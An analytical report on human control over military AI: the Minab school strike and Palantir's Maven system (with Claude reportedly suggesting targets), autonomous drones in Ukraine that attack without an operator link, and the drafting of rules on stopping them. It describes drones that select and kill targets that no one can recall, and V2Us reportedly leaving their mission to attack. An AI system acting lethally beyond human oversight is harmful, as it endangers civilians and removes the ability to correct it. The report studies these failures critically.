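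| CNN, in Cohen, July | Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | Someone with authority decides |
| Bloomberg, in Erfan, September | Hurried staff expected software to flag old data, and no civilian-harm official looked | The information reaches the operator, and the operator understands it |

At Minab, the first step worked, because satellites had photographed the wall and the playground years earlier. The information did not get past the second step, and the last two steps never began, because nobody ordered the missiles to turn away. There were more than nine years to act, including six or seven after the analyst wrote the note, whereas the crew in the warehouse example had only seconds.

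The reported age of the imagery does not explain the error. The Decoder cites The New York Times as reporting that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the wall had stood for about three years, and the playground markings had been visible since at least 2018. Either the targeting staff used even older pictures, or someone looked at a picture of the school and mistook it for a naval building. In the second case, newer images alone would not have helped, because the reviewer also needed a reason to doubt the label.

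Commanders may have ignored the warnings because so many entries were old. Suppose, with invented figures, that 300 of the first 1,000 targets carried a warning about old data and that three of those 300 had become civilian buildings. A commander who ignored every warning would be right 99 times out of 100. But heeding a warning only means rechecking the target, which is a much smaller sacrifice than dropping it. At an hour each, 30 analysts could recheck all 300 in ten hours. Strikes on any targets they had not finished checking could wait until the second day. Waiting has a drawback, because sailors and boats leave a base once a war has begun, but the building would still be there.

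### The Maven Smart System and the first 24 hours

Central Command worked at this pace with the help of the Maven Smart System, an AI decision-support system made by the American company Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, radar, reports from human sources and other data. Staff can use it to plan a strike by clicking and dragging, which Albergotti reports condenses hours or days of work into minutes. It can also suggest targets and help staff compare ways of striking them, including the fuel and munitions required. Language models, including Anthropic's Claude, scan and summarise documents for it. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

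Accounts differ on how much of the target list came from AI. The Decoder reports that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti's sources said the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets, and that a fixed base like the one in Minab would have been on a list that people had compiled over decades. Both can be true if the software picked targets from that list, in which case it would have passed on the old label along with the coordinates.

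American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports. A day has 86,400 seconds, so that is one target every 86 seconds on average. It is tempting to conclude that each target got 86 seconds of review, but the figure describes how often weapons struck. Many people can review different targets at the same time, and they can start before the war does. The average review time is

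r = n × h / N

where n is the number of review teams, h is the time each team works and N is the number of targets. If 40 teams worked for 48 hours before the first strike, each of 1,000 targets could get 115 minutes. A single team that reviewed everything during the first day would have 86 seconds for each. The real time can also be shorter than 86 seconds at the step that matters most. A commander who personally approved all 1,000 targets in a six-hour session would spend about 22 seconds on each, however long the analysts had taken.

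The review times are not public. Bloomberg reported that the order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February, and that Maven helped staff build and vet target lists in minutes rather than hours. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former American official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review a target is "exceedingly small". This supports the view that reviews were short, but it does not establish how many seconds they took.

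The pace on the first day was also unusually fast. The total reached 13,000 targets after a month, or about 430 a day, which is roughly Israel's average in the first five weeks in Gaza. By July the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. A force that expects to work through its whole list can leave the entries with the oldest data until last.

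### Whether AI was to blame

Albergotti's sources blame people, and they are right about the origin of the mistake. The entry went out of date in 2016, and analysts left it uncorrected for years, with Maven playing no part in the error. Albergotti also argues that AI would probably not have made this error, because it can take in far more information than the people who maintain the lists. Even an internet search could have turned up the school.

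Critics of the campaign's speed are talking about a later stage, when someone could still have caught the mistake. Feldstein warns that when software does much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations, small design flaws can have outsized effects. According to Bloomberg, the Pentagon's unreleased review lists overreliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence and outdated images. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag any for Minab. This looks like an error of omission, as in the simulated flight experiment. People who believe software checks the age of the data have less reason to check it themselves.

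That account is hard to reconcile with CNN's, in which the warnings appeared and commanders bypassed them. The warnings may have been in a different system from the one the staff relied on, or the staff who expected a flag may not have been the people who dismissed one. Better software is the remedy if staff never saw a warning, but a rule is needed to stop commanders who see one and carry on.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The first point has some merit, since the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the database. But after the strike, the company gave Maven a new function to "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target". Erfan sees this as a fix for exactly the gap that investigators found. The new function suggests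 that such a check was technically possible and that nobody had insisted on it before the war. Adding it is not an admission of fault, and treating it as one would discourage companies from improving their products after accidents.

The evidence that haste contributed to the strike is fairly strong, because hurried staff are more likely to skip a new image or an optional vetting procedure, the checks most likely to have revealed the playground. Still, a slower campaign might not have saved the school, since analysts had reviewed the building several times in calmer years and left its entry unchanged. The evidence that AI was a separate cause is weaker, because commanders can bypass warnings in any war. Maven most likely contributed by letting commanders assemble so many targets so quickly that checking the old ones became an obstacle.

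The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* proposes, as a remedy, that human analysts know when to question a machine's recommendations. This would have been hard at Minab, because any recommendation based on the database would have agreed with it, and a reviewer needs evidence from another source to notice an error. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the same problem.

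### Would an automated cross-check have caught it?

Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could supply this evidence by comparing each target with publicly available services such as Google Maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review. The school was in business listings and its playground was visible in satellite images, so such a check would very probably have flagged it. Unlike the phone tracking in Gaza, the check would not have needed to be fast, because even an overnight search would have been years quicker than the existing process.

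It would also flag many lawful targets, because a map pin can be a hundred metres off and military bases may contain their own clinics and classrooms. Someone would have to review every flag, and commanders who bypassed the existing warnings could bypass these too. The check would be more useful if no flagged target could go forward until a named person had looked at a recent image and recorded its date. Commanders would probably want an exception for urgent targets, but a building that had been on a list for a decade would not qualify.

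Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that merely copies existing military tasks can make that kind of error faster. Lewis said militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them".

### Cuts to the civilian-harm staff

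The Pentagon also had staff whose work included challenging such assumptions. According to Human Rights Watch, American forces had improved their targeting in recent years by using several intelligence sources, bringing in teams to advise on the civilian environment, and confirming that a target was lawful before approving it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered cuts. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon dismantled most of its civilian-harm units and reduced their staff by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people across the department. The team at Central Command went from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

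Ten people who each worked 40 hours in the week before the war could have spent 24 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, while one person would have had less than two and a half minutes for each. Neither is enough for a full analysis, but 24 minutes is long enough to search a map for schools and compare two satellite images. A team that started with targets near towns could have spent longer on each of those. The old team might still not have prevented the strike, since nobody knows whether it would have examined this building in time or whether commanders in a hurry would have listened.

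The shortage of people who check targets also predates Hegseth's cuts. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the system, said targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. He nevertheless told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

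Human Rights Watch concluded that the United States had clearly not taken all feasible precautions. The UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime, and held that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said it did not consider the UN report credible. CNN's account of the warnings matters because a war crime requires intent or recklessness. An officer who never received the analyst's note was at most careless, but one who read a warning that the data was years old and approved the strike to save time is much closer to reckless.

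### The unreleased findings

As of 26 November 2026, O'Connor reports, the Pentagon had not released its findings. An officer from outside Central Command reportedly submitted a first version in April, and on 19 May Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. Almost everything known about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may want to blame another agency, commanders or the software.

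The Pentagon also skipped a standard review, in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, examine all the relevant images and other intelligence after a notable strike. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered one by early July. An American official replied that the independent investigation replaced it, and that the investigators had to be separate from any agency that might have had a role in the strike. That is a fair concern, because the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the old data. But Central Command had also allowed only a handful of officers to see what the investigators learned from service members, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran from the same database.

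## Drones in Ukraine that attack without a link to the operator

At Minab, nobody had new information to send to the missiles in flight. Drone crews in Ukraine often watch a target for most of the flight but lose the radio link just before impact, when they might want to call the attack off. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both now use drones that continue an attack without the link, and both have tested drones that choose their own targets.

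### Why jamming leads to autonomy

A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies a drone uses, so the drone's receiver cannot pick out the operator's commands. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, which usually favours the jammer. If the operator is 10 kilometres from the drone, and an equally powerful jammer beside the target is 500 metres from it, the noise reaches the drone 400 times more strongly than the command. Links therefore tend to fail late in the flight. The crew may also lose the drone's video when it drops close to the ground, because hills and buildings block the signal.

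A drone that trails a fibre-optic cable avoids jamming, so the operator keeps the camera picture and control of the drone. But in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) notes that the cable adds weight, which reduces the drone's explosive load and endurance. Software that lets the drone finish an attack without the operator adds much less weight. On the Molniya, a Russian attack drone made of foam and plywood, the operator locks on to a target in the camera picture. An onboard computer follows the patch of the picture that stands out from its background and steers the drone towards it. If the link to the operator fails, the drone continues its attack.

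This kind of guidance is now common. Bondar reports that every mass-produced Molniya has it, and that Russia launched about 2,200 of one model in September 2025. According to Trench Art, a site that covers the war, Ukraine extended this guidance to small quadcopters in 2025 and to longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. Because the drone no longer needs anything from the operator, jamming doesn't stop it, but the operator can no longer stop it either.

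### The soldiers' and developers' case

Ukraine has far fewer soldiers than Russia and wants machines to replace them in direct combat. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS that draws on dozens of interviews, calls this aim "an existential necessity". The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026) likewise stresses the need to preserve soldiers' lives. The radio link can also endanger a drone's crew. Bondar describes how Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, hunts the antennas and satellite terminals that Ukrainian drone teams depend on. A crew whose drone needs no link could leave its position right after launch.

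Autonomous navigation also raised the drones' success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, according to CSIS, so a crew needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. New operators can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day. Software does not get tired or frightened, and its developers believe it can spot some decoys that fool people.

These figures also support a humanitarian argument, because a drone that loses its operator still comes down somewhere with its explosive. At a success rate of 15 per cent, a crew uses an average of 6.7 drones for each hit, and 5.7 miss. At 75 per cent, it uses 1.3, and 0.3 miss. Near a town, that reduction could save more people than an operator's occasional chance to abort an attack. The benefit may be smaller than it looks, because Ukrainian forces, according to CSIS, expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable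 radius" of the target, not at an exact point.

An army that gave up this technology on its own would also face an enemy that still had it. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* considers the question from the perspective of a country fighting to survive. Ukraine is buying more of the technology. Шподарева (2026), in *Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі*, reports that the defence ministry tested homing modules from seven makers against moving ground targets and recommended six for purchase.

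The case for software that flies a drone the last stretch to a target a person has chosen is very strong, because the success rates mainly measure that task. They are not evidence that a drone is good at choosing whom to attack.

### When the last moment to stop falls

After locking a target, the operator can intervene for as long as the link works and the drone can still turn. CSIS reports that recognition software once worked from about 300 metres away, but now works from an average of 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers those distances in 12, 40 and 80 seconds. A longer range helps the crew lock the target before the drone gets close to a jammer, but it also lengthens the period in which nobody may be able to stop the attack. The crew cannot know when the link will fail, so it can rely on being able to call off the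 attack only until it locks the target.

Other drones search an area and attack a target only after a person approves it. The link has to work at the moment of approval, when the drone is often close to enemy jammers. If the link fails before then, the drone does not attack, which protects nearby civilians but doesn't help soldiers who need the target destroyed. A force under pressure could solve that problem by removing the approval step. craigssmith argues in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that the gap between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons is narrower than most policymakers have wanted to admit.

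A drone that searches for and attacks targets without an operator may have no radio. Bondar describes the V2U, a Russian drone with a range of 40 to 60 kilometres. The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems, but those from October and November had no means of communication. If such a drone flies 60 kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour, the people who launched it cannot call off the attack during the 36-minute flight.

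| How the drone attacks | Last chance to send a stop order if the link works | Last chance if the enemy cuts the link |
|---|---|---|
| Operator locks a target and software flies the last stretch | When the drone is almost too close to turn | Just before the link fails |
| Software finds a target and a person approves it | When the drone is almost too close to turn | Just before the link fails; without approval, there is no attack |
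| Drone searches and attacks alone | Launch, or the switch to attack mode if it has a link until then | The same, or earlier if the link fails first |

The last moment to stop an attack comes earlier than the times in the table, because someone must first notice the change and decide what to do. Crews also need to know roughly when the drone will strike. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* relays a Wall Street Journal account of three Ukrainian drones that flew towards a Russian position and set the timing of their attack among themselves. Even if people choose the target for such a group, they may not know how long they have to call off the attack.

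### The test near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist published the first report of soldiers being killed by drones that searched for targets on their own, *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*. Its source, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described a single test about two years earlier. According to SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026), ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to a set area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. There they switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which they attacked whatever they found.

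The crew had no video and no connection to the drones. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that "everything it sees will be killed". If that is accurate, people chose the area, the software selected victims within it, and no one could have stopped a particular attack.

The drones' design is better established than the deaths attributed to them. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that the Ukrainians sent piloted drones over the area afterwards and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers. They concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them, but on an active front, artillery or another drone could have done so. In August, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated the report as unconfirmed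 and dated the test to around mid-2024. SOFX places it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, which fits 2023 better.

Kokhanovskyy sells drones and has a reason to advertise what they can do, though admitting to an indiscriminate attack mode seems an unlikely way to promote them. The test also appears to have been exceptional. Kokhanovskyy said the company had not repeated it, and a Ukrainian commander said his own pilots use only semi-autonomous systems in which people make the key decisions.

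There were probably few civilians so close to the fighting, but there may have been wounded or surrendering soldiers, whom the law also protects. CSIS quotes a Russian prisoner who saw only drones on the battlefield until he surrendered. A soldier in that position may have only a drone to surrender to. In this test, no video reached the crew, so nobody can say whether the two dead men had tried to surrender.

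### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 3 July 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, warned that Russia had begun using an autonomous version of the Molniya drone on a large scale in the southern city of Zaporizhzhia. *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (Костенко, 2026) quotes his advice that drone detectors no longer helped. Such detectors typically pick up a drone's radio signals. If a drone sends none, the people it attacks lose that warning, and its operator cannot control it.

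Three days later a drone exploded near a petrol station in the city. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. On 24 August, The New York Times attributed the deaths to an experimental AI system. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence, which came from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. The drone was one of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. They had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They carried Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, civilian modules that cost a few hundred dollars. The officials said that the computer in the fatal drone was unencrypted, which let experts read the terrain images the drone used for navigation and the code for the kinds of targets it recognised.

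This evidence is much better than the evidence for Bakhmut, but almost all of it comes from one side in the war. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but the article does not show the one that killed the three civilians. The Insider reports that Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own. This establishes which computer the drones carried, but the account of what the computer did depends on the Ukrainian analysis of its code.

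The drone seems to have had less freedom than those at Bakhmut. Investigators believe that operators sent it to this particular petrol station and that its software then looked for propane tanks to hit. It failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before it reached the tanks, so the immediate cause of the deaths was a failure of navigation. An operator with a live picture might have steered round the building or away from the people. But a link would have protected them only if the crew had wanted to spare them, and the crew had chosen to attack a petrol station in a city, where a successful strike on the propane tanks could have killed more people.

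The Insider reports that Bondar called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Bondar had already written in an April report that Russia kept using the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". The same report describes a May 2025 incident in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. But the V2Us intercepted over the next two months still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the group. The missing antennas make that much less likely in the Zaporizhzhia case.

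Meduza reports that, according to Ukraine, Russia had been testing autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia since May. It also reports that Ukraine is testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, with no reported deaths. In November, an AFP report in Gulf News, *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), said that autonomous weapons of this kind were not yet in widespread use.

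### What a drone can do when its link fails

Designers have to decide beforehand what a drone will do if it loses contact. Each choice has a military cost.

| Response | Effect on people near the target | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Nobody can call off the attack | None if the target is still right |
| Return | They are safe | Range falls by about half; an armed drone flies back towards its own side and may reveal the crew's position |
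| Circle | They are safe while it waits | Battery runs down, the enemy can shoot at it, and the jamming may outlast it |
| Disarm | They are safer, though the drone may still fall on them | The attack fails, and the enemy may recover the drone |
| Self-destruct | It depends on where the drone explodes | The attack fails, and so does any chance to use the drone again |

The Molniya is set to continue its attack if it loses the link to its operator. Any other response would let the enemy prevent the attack by jamming, so a drone that always broke off would lose most of the advantage its software was meant to provide. Losing the drone itself matters less, because a Molniya initially cost about $300 and a crew could send another, but the second drone would face the same jamming.

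Returning is technically possible. CSIS describes a test in which a drone with a guidance kit from the Ukrainian company ZIR System flew three miles and came back to its starting point without GPS. But a Molniya-2, which can reach 80 kilometres on a one-way flight, would have to turn back after about 40. A drone that disarms itself could be captured and studied. In Zaporizhzhia, some of the drones failed to explode, and Ukrainian experts obtained nearly intact hardware. Encryption, which CSIS recommends, would protect the software, but someone would still have to make the explosive safe.

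A force could set drones that lose their link to continue over a trench but disarm over a town. It could also limit how long they may fly without contact. With a ten-second limit, a drone flying at 25 metres a second would attack only if the link lasted until it was within 250 metres of the target. A jammer that cut the link at 500 metres would still stop the attack, so the force would lose some successful attacks in return for a more recent human check. That seems reasonable in a town, but hard to ask of soldiers under attack from a tank.

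### Limits on area, time and target type

If nobody can intervene after launch, people can still restrict where the drone goes, how long it stays active and what it may attack. Suppose civilians arrive independently and at a steady rate. The chance that at least one enters the area while the drone is active is

P = 1 − e^(−rAt)

where r is the number of arrivals per square kilometre per hour, A is the area and t is the time in hours. With one arrival per square kilometre every two hours, a drone that searches one square kilometre for five minutes has a 4 per cent chance of sharing it with a newcomer. If it searches four square kilometres for an hour, the chance is 86 per cent. Small areas and short periods therefore help a great deal, and the battery of a small quadcopter imposes a short period anyway.

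The calculation covers only people who arrive after launch. Someone must first establish that the area is empty, which is never true of a petrol station in a working city. The drone must also determine its position accurately. Without GPS, it may navigate by comparing the ground with stored images, and a 300-metre error in its position shifts the whole permitted area by 300 metres. If the seven V2Us did leave their mission on their own, either they had no firm boundary or the software did not enforce it.

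A limit on target type does not protect people standing near the target. The Zaporizhzhia drone was reportedly limited to propane tanks at one petrol station, and it still killed three people. A rule that allowed drones to attack only tanks and air-defence vehicles on an evacuated stretch of front would be much safer. It would also spare most soldiers who surrender on foot. A limit on area cannot protect them, because soldiers surrender where the fighting is. Commanders would object that the rule would also protect enemy infantry from the drones, and infantry do much of the attacking.

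Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that once an enemy jams a drone, only what people entered before launch remains relevant to their liability, and nobody can verify afterwards what the drone detected. At Zaporizhzhia, in his words, the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". Choosing a category can still be reckless, and it was in this case if the operators knew people would be at the station.

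### Whether the drone could notice a change itself

Software on the drone could in principle stop the attack in the operator's place if it detected a civilian or a surrender. The Molniya's basic tracker cannot do this because it has no category for people.

More advanced drones carry software trained on labelled pictures to sort objects into categories. ZIR's kit can identify infantry, tanks and trucks, as well as civilian cars and minivans. A designer could use those categories to forbid a strike on a tank when a minivan is nearby. That would spare some civilians who arrive near the target, but not a family inside a military truck, and it might wrongly protect soldiers, who also travel in civilian cars.

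Distance makes the task harder. The height of a person in the picture, in pixels, is roughly

n = Wh / (2R tan(φ/2))

where W is the width of the picture in pixels, h is the person's height, R is the distance and φ is the camera's angle of view. With a picture 1,920 pixels wide and a 60-degree view, a person 1.8 metres tall takes up 3 pixels at 1 kilometre and 30 pixels at 100 metres. The software could lock on to a tank from 1 kilometre away, where the tank is about 12 pixels long, but could not see whether someone beside it had raised their hands. At 100 metres it might, with four seconds left at 25 metres a second. That is the same as the reported last chance to abort a Switchblade 300. A narrower lens would show people sooner but less of their surroundings.

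An operator watching through the drone's camera would see the same image that its software processes. But Ukrainian crews often have a second drone watching the target, and a person can combine the two views with what they know about the place. A person can also recognise a situation they weren't prepared for, such as a soldier waving a bandage instead of a white flag to surrender.

Software is weakest when the scene differs from its training pictures. CSIS lists fog, rain, snow, darkness, camouflage and dense towns among the conditions that impair recognition, and says the models need constant updates from the battlefield. Developers in Ukraine train small models on small sets of pictures so that the models can run on cheap chips. A model that learned to recognise civilians from pictures of people walking upright in summer clothes may miss someone crawling through snow under a blanket. It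 may also give a wrong answer a high confidence score, so a rule to break off when confidence is low would not catch every mistake. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, does not think larger models would solve the problem yet. Gulf News quotes him as calling frontier systems "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons.

Surrender is harder to detect than a person's presence because it depends on what the person is doing, and there are fewer images of it to train on. If raised hands always stopped an attack, some enemy soldiers would raise them and then go back to their guns. An operator can keep a suspicious soldier in view and wait, but a small drone on its last minutes of battery has to attack or give up. A force that followed the law would have to accept that some soldiers would escape by faking surrender, and armies fighting for survival will be reluctant to accept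 this.

The simplest useful rule may be for the drone to break off its attack whenever a person appears near the target vehicle or building. This avoids judging who is a civilian or who has surrendered. The rule cannot work for drones that target infantry, and the drone would still fail to detect people indoors. Ukraine already tests homing modules against moving targets. In the same trials, it could move a dummy into view at different distances, in snow and at dusk, and count how often each module turned away in time.

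## Rules on stopping an attack: the US directive and the UN text of 2026

The armies fighting in Ukraine decide for themselves what a drone does when its link fails. Two documents are meant to settle some such questions in advance. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is Pentagon policy and binds American forces. The other document, which is not yet binding on anyone, is a set of elements for a possible treaty. The UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopted it on 4 September 2026. The GGE meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs.

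### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It applies to autonomous weapons and to semi-autonomous ones, which may use software to steer but attack only targets that an operator has selected. Designers must enable commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not require a person to approve each strike.

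The US directive's main rule on stopping is that a weapon must complete its attack within a period, an area and any other constraints "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a valley for 20 minutes, and a headwind slows it down. If it has found nothing after 20 minutes, it may not keep searching without further input from an operator.

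This rule guards against a weapon departing from its plan, but it does not help when circumstances change and the plan no longer fits them. In the refugee example, the weapon was inside its area and had 80 minutes left when the tractors arrived. It could have struck the troop carrier among them without breaking any limit the commander had set. The commander could also forbid the weapon to attack when civilians are nearby, but this helps only if the weapon can detect them.

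The directive also requires displays and controls to be "readily understandable to trained operators", to show the system's status clearly, and to come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The arrangement that led to the destruction of the American F/A-18 in 2003, in which "ready" meant "fire", would be hard to reconcile with these rules. But a system's status doesn't include what is happening around its target, so a display that showed a full battery, a working camera and a locked target could meet the requirement without showing that a family had walked up to the target.

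The testing rules are more demanding. The Pentagon must test these weapons in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. A fair test of an attack drone would therefore include jamming, so commanders could see what the drone does when nobody can communicate with it.

The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. It calls an autonomous weapon "operator-supervised" if an operator can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", an arrangement known as a human on the loop. These weapons are exempt from the review if they target only objects and defend bases, ships or vehicles with people on them against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The 2023 version extended the exemption to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles.

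Patriot and Aegis seem to fit this description. The exemption makes sense, because a base under missile attack may have no time to wait for a human decision. However, the directive sets no minimum time for the operator to intervene, and Patriot crews in 2003 had about 15 seconds to veto an automatic launch. The restriction to objects also depends on the software recognising them correctly, and Patriot classified a Tornado jet with two people in it as a missile.

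Commanders make most of the decisions that affect whether an attack can be stopped. They decide where and for how long a weapon operates, whether a lost link should end the mission, and how much human judgment is "appropriate". This flexibility is useful because the supervision a weapon needs depends on where it operates. But a rule that judges a weapon against the commander's intentions is only as strict as those intentions. For example, a commander who intended a weapon to search a busy road for nine hours would satisfy the time limit.

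The deputy secretary of defense can waive the directive's senior review in cases of urgent military need, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

### The deactivation clause

The GGE tried to write rules for every country. For most of its three-year mandate it worked from a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised between rounds of talks. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the version of 18 December 2025, called on states to ensure that autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" a mechanism that makes them destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves.

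The words "and/or" weaken this clause a good deal. A weapon with a two-hour timer and no radio would comply, although nobody could call it off during that time. The draft also doesn't define "timely". For the missile in the warehouse attack, which had 40 seconds left when the family arrived, deactivation after 45 seconds would be too late. For a weapon that patrols for nine hours, a government might call a half-hour delay timely. The clause would be clearer if it required deactivation early enough to prevent a strike that new facts had made unlawful.

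The December draft contained other limits that work without a radio link. States were to restrict the types of targets a weapon could attack on its own, and the duration, area and number of those attacks. They were also to confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and its attacks to military objects.

The chair issued another draft on 5 June 2026, and a draft final report followed. By the last session, which began on 31 August, the separate measure on perimeters and military objects was gone, but the deactivation clause remained. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, listed the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon among the draft's contents.

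Several governments proposed changes to the clause that day. The changes differed in what would trigger the duty and how much freedom they left to states.

| Proposal | What it would require | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 draft | Timely deactivation, a mechanism on board, or both | A timer alone would be enough |
| China | Suitable deactivation and self-destruction functions "as needed", considered during development | Developers could decide that a weapon needs neither |
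| United States, on deactivation | Deactivation where feasible, once the weapon no longer serves its military purpose | Civilians may arrive while the purpose remains |
| United States, on intervention | Measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an attack where feasible | Armed forces could decide that intervention is not feasible |

The United States objected to "timely" because IHL sets no general time limit on how long a weapon may operate. It took its wording on deactivation from a CCW protocol on landmines. That wording suits mines, which may stay in the ground long after the fighting has moved elsewhere, but it would not have helped the family at the warehouse, because destroying the rockets still served a military purpose when the family arrived.

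The second American proposal is closer to what an operator needs because it concerns a particular attack rather than the whole weapon, as the deactivation clause does. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial automatic transcript, the delegation proposed measures "to redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement". It presented this as a response to governments worried about long gaps between a human decision and its effects.

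They added that intervention is sometimes not feasible. A force could rely on this exception by buying weapons without receivers, unless feasibility is interpreted as broadly as the ICRC interprets it.

India raised a more general objection. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that morning that some designs cannot be deactivated in time, and that sending a weapon to a different target might work as well. China pointed out that some small weapons already deactivate themselves when they lose their connection. Designers can evidently build this response, though the Chinese proposal would not require it.

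### How many attacks before someone must decide again

The chair had also proposed deleting the limit on the number of attacks a weapon may carry out autonomously, arguing that the draft already limited the "scale" of an operation. Norway wanted to restore the limit, which it considered practical guidance that keeps a weapon's actions in line with its commander's decisions. Egypt called the limit one of the few safeguards that anyone could count and verify.

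Suppose an air-defence system fires every five seconds, and its operator needs 20 seconds to realise that it is shooting at friendly aircraft and switch it off. The system will fire four times before the operator stops it. A limit of two attacks before someone must renew the authorisation would halve that number, even if the operator reacted no faster.

The same limit would be dangerous against six real missiles, because four would get through unless somebody renewed the authorisation in time. The Czech Republic made this objection, noting that a defence against many incoming threats may need many attacks in a short period. A fixed number for all weapons would therefore be a bad rule. The December draft instead asked states to set the number, and they could have chosen 50 for a ship's defences and one for a drone searching near a village.

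### "Control and human judgment"

The December draft called for "human judgement and control". Before the final session, the chair reversed the phrase to "control and human judgment". "Human" naturally describes both nouns in the original order but may describe only judgment in the new one, so a timer or software could supply the control.

The United States welcomed this because automated controls have carried out human decisions in weapons for decades. Israel had objected to the old phrase because it might imply continuing human control while a weapon operates. The United Kingdom said that controls exercised by people are only one part of what compliance may require. With an automatic boundary, for example, a person chooses where it lies and the software stops the weapon from crossing it.

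Pakistan's delegate answered that people set the area, the duration and the target profile, and keep the ability to deactivate a weapon. The delegate said that leaving out "human" before "control" would encourage the idea that a machine could control itself. Egypt was more concerned that legal judgment come first, because someone has to judge what the law requires before a control can put that judgment into effect. Otherwise, a government might call a weapon compliant because it had the right technical safeguards.

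To balance the change, the chair offered a second sentence, under which people would exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that it would comply with IHL. This restored the reference to people but created a bigger problem for anyone concerned about circumstances changing later. Norway read it as suggesting that a decision before activation could be enough. Pakistan feared that making the determination could replace having any control.

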